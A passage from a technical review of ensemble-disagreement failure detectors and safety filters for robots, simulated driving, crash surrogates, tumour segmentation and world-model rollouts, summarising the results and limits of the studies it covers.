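In the same study, a simpler score, the variance of a single policy's sampled actions, caught only 26% of the failures on the box task. Scores that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked caught nearly all the failures, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run with unfamiliar box sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of the runs with those sizes, so unfamiliar inputs were often safe.

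GPT-4o, one of the vision-language models in the study, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow for an impending collision. *FailBench* (2026) evaluates thirteen failure detectors and links their errors to the difficulty of telling an object's rough movement from physical contact.

Agia adds in a later dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), that the two types may not cover all failures, and that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. An alarm at any point in a failed run counted as a detection, so some detections may have come too late to help.

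### The best results for ensembles: driving

Ensembles did much better at predicting when a simulated car would leave the track. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained many copies of DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. All the training images showed sunny conditions. The test set contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some happened in extreme weather or darkness, some in moderate weather, and the rest in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks steering.

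Grewal and colleagues recorded the ensemble's variance on normal sunny drives and fitted a probability curve to the readings. They then set the threshold at a level that only about 1 in 1,000 normal readings should exceed.

With five members, the ensemble caught 100% of failures one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. Earlier work with this simulator suggests that three seconds is enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph. Averaged over the three warning times, the ensemble caught 94% of failures, and 78% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an older monitor that measures how badly a network reconstructs the camera image, caught 79%, with 60% of its alarms correct. A common substitute for an ensemble, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, caught 92%, but only 37% of its alarms were correct. Five members needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, so computing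 time was not an obstacle.

Three seconds ahead, an ensemble of five caught every failure in extreme weather but only 70% in moderate weather. This fits the theory behind the trigger, since snow at night looks very different from the sunny training images, while light rain looks more like them and can still send the car off the track. An ensemble of fifty also caught 70% in moderate weather, but it raised far fewer false alarms across all the tests.

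Two features of the study probably made the task easier. First, the ensembles seem to have scored recordings of cars that other networks were driving. An ensemble is less likely to share the driving network's mistakes when that network is not a member, particularly when the network is faulty and every member has passed a driving test. Second, Grewal and colleagues chose the threshold setting that gave each method the best results on the same failures. This matters less for the ensembles, which did well at every setting.

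### Large models that control robots

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training five of them takes a lot of computation. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, mention a project that fine-tuned several separately, but they use a method that needs less computation. They make four copies of one trained model, each with small random changes to its weights, and measure the variance of the actions across all five models. Only the original controls the robot.

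They set the threshold using 50 successful runs on familiar tasks, so that at most 5% of similar runs should cause a false alarm. They then ran 6,000 simulated tests in 12 groups, with new object positions, new surroundings or objects that looked different. A test counted as a failure if the robot did not complete the task.

Of the five methods Lee and Har compared, theirs scored highest on two summary measures. Its average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.866, where 0.5 is chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.760. The method could have reached that figure by catching 76% of failures with false alarms on 24% of successful runs, or by catching 57% with false alarms on 5%.

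Performance varied a lot across the 12 groups. The method had the highest AUROC in 5 of them. A score based on the spread of one model's sampled movements also led in 5, and two novelty detectors led in one each. In one group with moved objects, where the robot failed 79% of the time, the AUROC for disagreement fell to 0.640. But disagreement caught some failures that look like learned habits. In one run, the score crossed the threshold before the robot put a bowl where the plate had been during training.

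On a real robot, a novelty detector caught failures better than disagreement did. Lee and Har trained the robot to pick up a green cup and tested it on a black one, with 30 successful and 20 failed runs. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector that measures only how unfamiliar the model's internal representation is. They suggest novelty may be a better guide to failure when the robot has one narrowly defined task.

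The strength of the random changes also matters. In a separate set of runs with the green cup, the AUROC was 0.750 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.400, which is worse than chance, at a strength of 0.3. Lee and Har needed ten failed runs to choose the right setting, so an engineer without any recorded failures would have to guess.

Other researchers have stopped relying on disagreement for these models. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the model's internal features from successful and failed runs, and tests it on new tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the consistency of successive plans with a measure of how unusual the internal features are. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. The feature measure tended to catch more failures when the robot endlessly repeated the same attempt or fell back on default actions that did not suit the situation. These resemble the steady failures that Sentinel's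 consistency score missed.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Both studies that compared warning times found that failures were harder to predict further in advance. Measures of variation, whether between ensemble members or over time, tended to work best when the robot's behaviour became unstable or the input was very unfamiliar. They missed many failures in which the robot steadily did the wrong thing.

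Combining the results into one detection rate would be misleading. Five-member ensembles caught 9% of failures in navigation, 84% in manipulation and 84% in driving three seconds ahead, and the average of 59% is not close to any of these. The thresholds came from hand tuning in the first two cases and from normal drives in the third. The false alarms are not comparable either, because Jeong and colleagues counted whole runs, while Grewal and colleagues counted short stretches of driving.

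The studies also define failure differently. A car leaving the road, a gripper closing on nothing and a robot running out of time each count as one failure, and only Kenton and colleagues separated harmless timeouts from catastrophes. Suppose 84 of 100 failures are dropped cups and 16 are collisions with people. A trigger that catches every dropped cup but no collisions has a detection rate of 84%, yet nearly all the expected harm remains.

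Finally, these studies compared alarms with outcomes but did not measure what happened after a fallback took over. EnsembleDAgger did hand control to an expert, but in its pendulum test that expert could recover from any state defined as safe, which a tired supervisor with three seconds to react might not be able to do.

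## What makes ensemble members wrong in the same way?

When all the ensemble members make the same mistake, disagreement stays low and the trigger misses the failure. The members often differ only in their random starting weights. They usually share their training data, architecture and training objective, and any of these can lead them all to the same error.

### Shared data and model form

Even simple models can all be wrong in the same way. On dry asphalt, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose an engineer fits five straight lines to stopping distances, each from a different sample of stops at speeds between 0 and 20 m/s. With plenty of data, the lines are almost identical, and at 30 m/s they all predict about 34 m, when the true distance is 57 m. More data from the same speeds would make the lines agree more closely but wouldn't correct this error, because a straight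 line is the wrong form.

Neural networks are much more flexible, but they can converge in a similar way. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks to replace a slow simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The designs differed only in the thicknesses of two steel parts. All ten had the same architecture and learned from the same 85 simulated crashes, but they started with different weights and saw the examples in different orders.

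Chavare tested them on five other simulations, following one point on the front of the beam through 101 time steps. The table shows how often the true displacement was within two standard deviations of the ensemble's mean, which should happen about 95% of the time. It also includes dropout, the method from the driving tests that randomly switches off parts of a single network.

| Test run | Ensemble: width of band | Ensemble: steps covered | Dropout: width of band | Dropout: steps covered |
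|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 mm | 5% | 14.5 mm | 100% |
| 37 | 3.7 mm | 6% | 14.3 mm | 100% |
| 83 | 10.0 mm | 65% | 15.3 mm | 100% |
| 5 | 11.1 mm | 67% | 12.6 mm | 100% |
| 33 | 11.1 mm | 67% | 14.1 mm | 100% |

Nine of the ten networks were almost equally accurate, with average errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. In runs 16 and 37, these nine agreed almost perfectly but shared a bias, so the true value lay outside their narrow band at nearly every step.

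The wider bands in the other runs came from the tenth network, which trained badly and had an average error of 6.69%. If nine members agree and the tenth differs from them by 9 mm, the band is about 11 mm wide. Discarding the bad network would have made the ensemble more accurate but removed most of its disagreement.

Five test runs and one point on the beam are not much evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The paper is also inconsistent, because in the three runs with wide bands, the listed thickness of one part is above the maximum given for the design range. If the listed values are right, these designs were outside the intended range, and the theory behind the trigger predicts the extra disagreement.

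Dropout's perfect coverage is less useful for a trigger than it sounds, because its band was wide in every run and hardly followed the error. The run with the narrowest band had the third-largest error of the five. A threshold on a score that barely changes will be crossed almost always or almost never. The dropout network's average error was also higher, at 4.50% compared with 2.89% for the ensemble.

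### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. If every slippery road in the training images has a warning sign beside it, a network can predict the grip from the sign and ignore the road surface. The sign is easier to detect, so training tends to push every member towards the same shortcut.

This suggests that shortcuts should make members agree, but in their main experiment Wimmer and colleagues found that shortcuts made them disagree. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and coloured the training images red, green or blue by class. They trained ensembles of three small networks on these images, then tested them on uncoloured images of the digit 0, which was not in the training data.

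When every training image was coloured, the members gave confident but conflicting answers for most of the zeros, and mutual information was close to its maximum. Ensembles trained without colours gave a wide range of scores on the same zeros, and few reached full disagreement. The shortcut therefore made the unfamiliar digit easier to detect. The published charts cover only the least confident 20% of predictions, so they probably overstate the typical level of disagreement.

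The networks trained on colours had learned very little about shape. On uncoloured images of the familiar digits, their accuracy was 41%, compared with 97% for networks trained without colours and 33% for guessing. They had seen no uncoloured images in training, so their outputs on these images could diverge. When only half of the training images were coloured, accuracy on uncoloured digits was 95% and the effect on disagreement was weaker.

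Wimmer and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, a single coloured pixel in the corner of the image, which raised disagreement less than full colouring did. When the pixel was present in every training image, the members began to agree again in later rounds of training, which they describe as "a sort of model collapse". The same shortcut can raise or lower disagreement depending on how long the networks train.

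The cue was missing in all these tests. Wimmer and colleagues note that the conflict could disappear if every member adopted the same shortcut, but they did not test a misleading cue, such as a red 7. The members have all learned that red means 1 to 3, so they would probably all confidently assign a red 7 to that class.

The warning sign is more dangerous than the colours because most roads in the training images have no sign, so a missing sign is familiar and associated with good grip. On a slippery road without a sign, all the members would predict good grip and the trigger would not fire. An uncoloured digit, by contrast, was unlike anything in the training set, where every digit was coloured.

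### Model size

Larger networks can disagree less even when they are no more accurate. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch proposes an explanation that starts from groups of networks. Take 24 trained networks, divide them into equal groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure the disagreement between the groups. The total splits into two parts:

$$\text{total disagreement} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{disagreement within groups}$$

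As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average prediction of all the networks that the training procedure could produce, so the group averages converge and the first term goes to zero. If the networks are independent, the variance between averages of 12 networks is a twelfth of the variance between single networks. Averaging shrinks the first term even though the individual networks differ as much as before.

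Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained to recognise ten kinds of object and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar inputs. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the disagreement on house numbers fell sharply and became a slightly less reliable way to tell them from familiar objects.

His hypothesis is that a wide network already acts like one of these groups. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, so the final prediction resembles an average over many smaller networks. He trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and compared different widths:

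| | Original width | 128 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 97.97% | 98.50% |
| Average mutual information, digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Average mutual information, images of clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC for telling clothing from digits | 0.824 | 0.848 |

With larger networks, disagreement on clothing fell by half, although none of the networks had trained on clothing. But disagreement on digits fell by three quarters, so disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better than before. In this test, an engineer who moved to a larger network would miss more unfamiliar inputs unless they reset the threshold. The result may not hold for harder tasks. Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse for similar networks trained on photographs of objects.

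If this account is right, making the networks larger removes the disagreement caused by random starts but not the errors from shared data. The networks converge on an average that includes any bias in the training procedure. Kirsch also draws a connection, which he calls speculative, between his hypothesis and a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, as he describes it, every random start leads to the same function. Young's formula, by contrast, leaves some spread from the starting weights even when the networks fit the data exactly.

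If a large network still contains this variety, it should be possible to recover it. Kirsch trained ten masks on one network, 64 times as wide as the original, with each mask keeping some of the network's weights and blocking the rest. The training objective rewarded the masks for differing from each other while keeping each masked network accurate on the digits.

The ten masked networks all came from a single trained network, yet they disagreed about three quarters as much on clothing as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Their average mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for the separately trained networks. The masked networks were worse at telling clothing from digits, with an AUROC of 0.827 compared with 0.848.

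Kirsch also split up large pretrained image classifiers. These classifiers average over regions of the image before making a prediction. He removed that step so that each region produced its own prediction, and used the disagreement between those predictions as the score. He describes the results as mixed but promising, and notes that recovering the spread does not prove that hidden averaging shrank it.

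### Common origin

An engineer could also combine models from different developers. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 vision-language models from 8 families on three sets of questions about images. Models in the same family share an architecture, training data and training methods. On the main set, the correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families.

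To express this as a number of independent voters, Bugaud used the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of several independent directions:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This formula gives 17 if the models are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of $M$ models has the same correlation $r$, it becomes $M/(1+(M-1)r^2)$, so 17 models with a correlation of 0.55 are equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. The actual values were 2.86 on the main set and 3.59 and 2.49 on the other two.

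Common origin explains only part of the correlation. It was 0.53 even between models from different families, and some of that probably has nothing to do with training, since a blurry picture or a badly worded question lowers every model's score. Two models can also both be wrong but give different answers, which a trigger would register as disagreement.

Models that start from the same weights are even more closely related. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) compared two ways of building an ensemble. In one, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of the data, then blended the two sets of weights to create more members. In the other, they trained the members from different starting weights on the same half.

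With ResNet, a widely used image architecture, pairs of blended members gave the same wrong answer 19.7% of the time, compared with 10.5% for pairs with different starts. When both members of a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer in 81% of cases if they were blended, and in 56% even if they had different starts. Blending makes members similar by design, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the shared start.

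Hepburn and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that continued training from the same pre-trained weights ended up in the same region of weight space. Members of an ensemble made from a single trained model, like Lee and Har's, may therefore share more errors than members of a conventional deep ensemble, although Lee and Har's method still detected many failures.

### Outdated goals

Members can also share an error because the task has changed since they learned it. This happened in Mesto and Cruz's grid world, where the methods with the most agreement among teachers did slightly worse than picking a teacher at random. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to weighting votes by confidence. A teacher that knew the old goal well can remain confident after the goal has moved, so its outdated advice gets more weight.

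An analysis of 30 random seeds found a weak positive correlation (0.277) between disagreement and performance, whereas a safety trigger assumes that more disagreement means more danger. The correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in performance, so disagreement was a poor predictor of either good or bad performance.

An ordinary ensemble could be more vulnerable to shared errors than four separate teachers, because its members usually learn from the same recordings. If a warehouse moved its loading bay, five robot policies trained before the move would all head for the old bay, and the camera images along the way would resemble the ones they were trained on.

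### Corrupted brain scans: a case where disagreement rose

Ensemble members can diverge even when they share training data and architecture. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. The networks had the same architecture and training scans and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers then artificially degraded 271 scans that none of the networks had trained on.

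A severe bias field, which is a smooth distortion of brightness across the image, raised disagreement by about 23%, and severe blur raised it by about 31%. Under the bias field, a single network's own uncertainty rose by only about 5% while its calibration error rose by about 25%, so disagreement was the better warning that the network had become less reliable.

The results probably differ from those of the crash simulations because the inputs differed. The corruptions made the scans unlike the training data, so the networks could diverge in their predictions. In runs 16 and 37 of the crash study, nine networks converged on the same wrong curve for a design close to those they had trained on. Random starts are more useful when the inputs are unlike the training data than when they are close to it.

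Even so, a rise of 23% or 31% in the average may be too small for a reliable alarm. By comparison, Kirsch's original networks disagreed nearly six times as much on clothing as on digits. Shet and colleagues do not report how many degraded scans a threshold would catch, or how many clean scans would cause false alarms. The severe bias field also did little damage, lowering a single network's score for overlap with the correct outlines only from 0.900 to 0.882.

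The model made more serious errors elsewhere in the study. It under-detected disease with several separate tumours in 16% to 19% of cases, and it tended to miss small tumours in scans from new groups of patients. Shet and colleagues could not test whether disagreement would have revealed these omissions, but it would not reveal a tumour that all three networks missed.

### Can engineers make the members more diverse?

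Training each member from its own random start is the best-supported method. In Hepburn and colleagues' comparison, ResNet ensembles with different starts shared fewer mistakes than the blended ones and were more accurate (78% versus 72%). This method requires a full training run for each member, and Shet and colleagues stopped at three members because each took about 29 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

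The earlier results on bagging and resampling suggest that giving the members different samples of the same data helps less. Hepburn and colleagues blended two networks trained on separate halves of the data, but the resulting members still shared many errors.

Samples from one dataset tend to have the same gaps. If no recorded road has a film on it, no sample will include such a road. Members would need data from different places or, to guard against outdated goals, from different periods. This could leave each member with less data, and none of these studies measured whether the extra diversity would make up for that.

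Using models with different architectures and developers reduces shared error, but not by much. By the correlation formula given earlier, lowering the error correlation from 0.67 to 0.53 would increase expected disagreement by about 40% for equally accurate models. Bugaud also kept only the best model from each family, which left 8 of the 17. Accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points on one set of questions and 0.74 on another, and stayed the same on the third.

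When Bugaud gave each model family one vote, the ensemble got 18% to 26% of the questions right that the best model had answered correctly but the ordinary weighted vote had not. The main problem with this rule is weak models. On the set that required reading text in images, it gave more influence to two models that were right less than half the time, and overall accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.3%. In a trigger, a weak member would often disagree because it was wrong itself, which would cause false alarms.

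Diversity training changes the training objective to reward members for differing from one another. Wimmer and colleagues mention versions that use penalties or expose members to unfamiliar data, but do not test them. The results so far are not encouraging. The reward that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried mostly made the members less accurate, and Kirsch's masks recovered much of the spread but did not improve detection.

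Rewarding members for being different can increase disagreement anywhere, including where they were right. It also cannot help with an invisible film on the road, because the film doesn't change the members' inputs. It could help with a visible sheen if engineers collected pictures of shiny roads and trained the members to disagree on them. But once engineers have found such roads, they could run a few brake tests there and train the members on the right answer instead.

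## Does disagreement track error in long predictions by world models?

A world model lets a controller try out actions before carrying them out. The model takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts the next state. To look further ahead, the software feeds that prediction back into the model with the next action, and repeats. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and every prediction in it after the first is based on a state the model itself predicted.

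### How error builds up

Every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. In one dimension, if $e_t$ is the error after $t$ steps,

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b$$

Here $b$ is the new error from a single step, and $a$ is the factor by which the system's dynamics stretch or shrink an existing error. Suppose $b$ is 0.01 in three systems, so the model is equally accurate over one step in each. If $a$ is 0.9, the total error levels off near 0.1. After 50 steps, it reaches 0.5 if $a$ is 1 and 11.6 if $a$ is 1.1.

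A disagreement score is at best an estimate of $b$. Each ensemble member predicts the next state from the current predicted state and the next action, and the software compares these predictions. The comparison can't show whether the real machine would be in the current predicted state, so the score leaves out $a\,e_t$.

This omission matters most when a rollout reaches a state that is common in the training data but wrong. Suppose a car begins to skid, which almost never happened in the training data, so the ensemble members disagree about the first step. If the world model then predicts a car driving straight along its lane, the next input resembles thousands of training examples. The members agree about every later step, and the disagreement score returns to normal even though the real car is sliding off the road.

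If wrong predictions instead lead to increasingly strange states, disagreement rises with the error, and the one-step score remains useful over a long rollout. Which of these happens depends on the model.

### Fifty steps without a camera

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from camera images. The model compresses each image into a latent state, a compact list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Each new camera image corrects the latent state, but an imagined rollout has no new images to correct it.

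The tests used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forward. Berger and colleagues trained the model five times on each task with different random seeds, and did the same for a variant whose latent states use categories instead of continuous numbers. Alongside each world model, they trained five small networks to predict the next latent state, and used the divergence between the five predictions as the disagreement score. The world model generated the rollouts, and the small networks only scored them.

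For each trained model, the ten states with the lowest disagreement served as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. Ten rollouts of 50 steps began from each start, for a total of 500 per setting across the five seeds. An added network decoded the body's position from every latent state. Running the same actions in the simulator from the same start gave the true position.

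In rollouts without new images, the predicted body drifted away from the simulated one, whether the start was familiar or unfamiliar. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. It began high in those from unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the same low level, while the position error kept growing.

The choice of starts may exaggerate the fall in disagreement, because states with the highest scores are likely to lead to states with lower scores, even in a good model. But this can't explain why the position error grew at the same time, or why it grew from familiar starts with no warning at any point. A poor decoder is also unlikely to explain the error, because the decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts when the model received a new image at each step.

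The model also systematically overestimated rewards when it received no new images, but its reward predictions were accurate when it did. Berger and colleagues compared the predicted reward at each step with the simulator's reward for the same actions, using 5,000 rollouts from random starts in each setting. A planner that relied on a rollout without new images would therefore be working from inflated rewards, with little disagreement to flag the error. A policy trained on these rollouts might also learn to exploit the error.

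### An attraction to familiar states

Berger and colleagues propose that the model's rollouts are drawn towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. To look for this, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the typical movement at each point as an arrow. Rollouts from unfamiliar starting points bent towards the main streams of arrows and then followed them.

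They compared this with an ensemble that predicts the physical state of a similar simulated cheetah, such as its joint angles and speeds. Its rollouts from unfamiliar starts became unstable instead of settling into a normal pattern. In such a model, a wrongly predicted joint angle can lead to an even more extreme one absent from the training data, so disagreement can rise with the error.

The plots are weaker evidence than the position measurements. Berger and colleagues call them qualitative and describe the results as "observations rather than definitive findings". They plotted only the best training run for each task and chose the rollouts with the highest and lowest average disagreement. Two-dimensional projections can also make different states look close together. Berger and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for the claim that disagreement tracks long-run error in physical-state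 models. They suspect the attraction comes from how the latent models learn to compress images, but they haven't tested this. The measured gap between disagreement and position error doesn't depend on that explanation.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of a similar jump. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the prediction showed the car jumping to a safe place. A safety system that checked only the predicted location would have approved the manoeuvre.

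### Adding distance from the training data

Donna Vakalis tested much shorter rollouts in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. The rank correlations reported earlier (0.678 for actions like the trained policy's and 0.027 for random ones) come from PreJEPA, a family of five predictors that share one frozen image network but started from different random seeds. For random actions, the 95% interval runs from −0.029 to 0.080, so the data are consistent with no relationship. A follow-up experiment separately varied how unusual the starting situation and the actions were, and disagreement became a worse guide to error as either moved away from the training data.

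PreJEPA's rollouts also moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, as expected from Berger and colleagues' account. But they did not show the full pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance as the sign of an attractor, and Vakalis does not use the attraction to explain the paper's results.

If disagreement is unreliable far from the training data, an obvious correction is to add a penalty for distance from the data. Vakalis combined the two with equal weights. In PreJEPA this improved the rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to two other families of world models:

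| Score | Rank correlation with error, TD-MPC2 | Rank correlation with error, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The correction made the ranking slightly worse in both families. The 95% intervals for the losses exclude zero, and all three LeWorldModel runs showed the same effect. Distance ranked errors less well than disagreement did, so giving it half the weight could easily dilute the better score. The correction may also fail in the same rollouts as the disagreement score, because when a rollout drifts into a familiar region, its predicted state moves closer to the training data as disagreement falls. These results rule out this fixed formula for general use, but other corrections might still work.

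The correlation of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 is good evidence that disagreement tracks error, because the test included unusual starts and actions. Part of the correlation may come from the broad difference between usual and unusual conditions, which is easier to detect than differences within either group.

A score can also track errors other than the ones that matter for safety. The PreJEPA correlations are for errors in image features, but a safety system needs to predict physical quantities such as speed. In a separate test, Vakalis applied different actions to a simulated cheetah and compared their real effects with those LeWorldModel predicted. The predicted changes in image features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones (a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means identical directions). But the part of the predicted change that encoded torso speed was nearly at right angles to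 the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so it would have been more accurate to assume that the actions had no effect on speed.

None of the five PreJEPA predictors showed this severe failure, and only one of three LeWorldModel runs did on a second task, in which a robotic finger spins an object.

Vakalis studied these two tasks with one physical quantity each, and tested the distance correction on only one task. All the rollouts lasted five steps, so the results do not show whether disagreement would still track error after 50 steps.

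### A safety filter for camera images

Seo and colleagues built a safety filter around the same type of world model that Berger and colleagues tested, and it prevented many failures. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the world model on recorded images and actions, with labels that mark visible failures. A classifier learns to recognise failure from the latent state.
2. They train a separate ensemble of predictors, ten for a simulated car and five for a robot arm, on the finished model's latent states. The disagreement score $u$ has the same form as mutual information, but uses a type of entropy that is easier to compute here.
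3. They set a threshold $\epsilon$ on held-out recordings using conformal calibration, which limits false alarms on similar data.
4. Every predicted state gets a safety margin, which is the lower of the classifier's margin and $\kappa(\epsilon - u)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier predicts failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold.
5. The software learns a safety value $V$ by trying out actions in rollouts of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm.
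6. In use, the filter predicts one step ahead for the proposed action. If the safety value there is high enough, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a fallback policy, trained to maximise the safety value, takes over.

Apart from a discount factor, the safety value follows this rule:

$$V_t = \min\{\text{margin}_t,\ \max_{\text{action}} V_{t+1}\}$$

The value is therefore the lowest margin on the safest available path. The minimum is useful because one step with high disagreement counts against the whole path, even if every later state looks familiar. In the skidding car example, the initial disagreement would still count after the ensemble members began to agree.

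The ensemble scores the step from one state to the next, not only the state where the step ends, which helps it detect sudden jumps into familiar states. In one test with the simulated car, a detector that used only the latent state identified 56% of the unsafe states. Adding the action raised this to 87%, and the ensemble identified 95%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tried two task policies, one trained by trial and error with rewards and one trained on demonstrations. They also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table shows the share of runs that ended in failure, and in the last column the share that timed out:

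| Task policy and blocks | Failures: no filter | Failures: filter without ensemble | Failures: filter with ensemble | Timeouts: filter with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, standard blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Demonstration-trained, standard blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Reward-trained, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Demonstration-trained, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

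The ensemble reduced failures in all four settings, but it also caused many runs to time out. Without the ensemble, the filter sometimes made things worse, presumably because it relied on predictions that were too optimistic. A simpler score, the variance of the members' mean predictions, gave a slightly lower failure rate in the first setting (18%), but 28% of runs timed out.

On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The replays failed 8% of the time with the ensemble in the filter and 82% of the time without it.

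Disagreement helped most when the training data contained few failures. In one experiment with the car, the training data combined 1,000 safe expert drives with a varying number of random drives, some of which entered the danger zone. With ten random drives, the ensemble raised the filter's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states from 79% to 93%. With 500 random drives, the filter reached 97% with or without the ensemble.

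### A filter that adds up uncertainty

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use an ensemble that predicts physical states. At each step, their filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe, changing the proposed action as little as possible. It accepts only plans that stay where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. In one dimension, the measure of certainty is

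$$G = \frac{\text{predicted noise variance}}{\text{predicted noise variance} + \text{disagreement}}$$

With the steering angles from the first example, a noise variance of 25 and a disagreement of 0.4 give a certainty of 0.98. When the disagreement rises to 32, the certainty falls to 0.44.

The filter also calculates how uncertainty accumulates. It surrounds the predicted path with a tube that is meant to contain every state the real system could reach. In one dimension, the tube's half-width $r$ grows according to

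$$r_{t+1} = |a|\,r_t + w + c$$

where $w$ is the largest possible noise in one step and $c$ allows for the error of treating curved dynamics as straight. The factor $a$ has the same role as before, except that it includes corrections the controller would make along the way. The whole tube must stay inside both the safe region and the certain region, and end where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

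Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains all reachable states, provided that several assumptions hold. One is that the model has negligible bias wherever the ensemble is sufficiently certain, which they argue is typically true if the networks are flexible enough. This assumption excludes shared errors, and the straight lines fitted to stopping distances in the previous section would violate it. The formula for the tube carries noise forward from step to step but has no term for a shared bias like $b$.

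The paper tests a simplified version of the filter on standard safety benchmarks. It reports "substantial improvements in exploration safety" over earlier filters that used neural networks, with performance similar to that of the learning method without a filter. Two of its authors also worked on *Biased Dreams*. The two papers are compatible because this one relies on disagreement for physical states, while *Biased Dreams* questions it for latent ones.

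### Would these tests expose the drift?

Seo and colleagues' filter is less exposed to the drift when the robot is working than during training. At work, each new image corrects the latent state, and the filter predicts only one step ahead. In Berger and colleagues' tests, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate under similar conditions. The long rollouts happen during training, when the software learns the safety value. If a rollout began from an unfamiliar start and the disagreement was above the threshold, the minimum would preserve that early warning. From a familiar start, there might be no warning to preserve, and the safety value could become too optimistic.

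Seo and colleagues counted failures in a simulator and on a real robot, so their tests would have picked up some of the consequences of drift. But they do not report how many of the remaining failures occurred while disagreement was low. The 20% failure rate in the first block test could include failures caused by drift, a poor fallback policy or a mistaken classifier. The car test is more informative because its true safety values are known. In the version with 50 random drives, the filter labelled 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% without the ensemble. Drift is therefore unlikely to have done much damage there, but the car is a simple system and its rollouts lasted at most 20 steps. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar regions, and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's own uncertainty.

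In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe another successful method, also using Dreamer and five one-step predictors. Average disagreement rose with rollout length on all four of their benchmarks, which seems at first to contradict Berger and colleagues. This may be because they rewarded their agent for seeking uncertain states, so its rollouts were more likely to head toward unfamiliar ones. They did not plot disagreement against the prediction errors of the same rollouts, so the rise does not show that disagreement tracked the error.

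Liu and colleagues used the score to discard unreliable rollouts from the agent's training. They flagged a step if its disagreement was more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth, and discarded a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps were flagged. With this filter and the reward for exploration, the agent drove 502 m on a simulated highway, compared with 391 m for the original Dreamer. Its crash intensity rose by 25%, roughly in line with the extra distance, so it drove further but not clearly more safely. The filter could miss a drift that affected most rollouts, because it compares each rollout only with others at the same depth.

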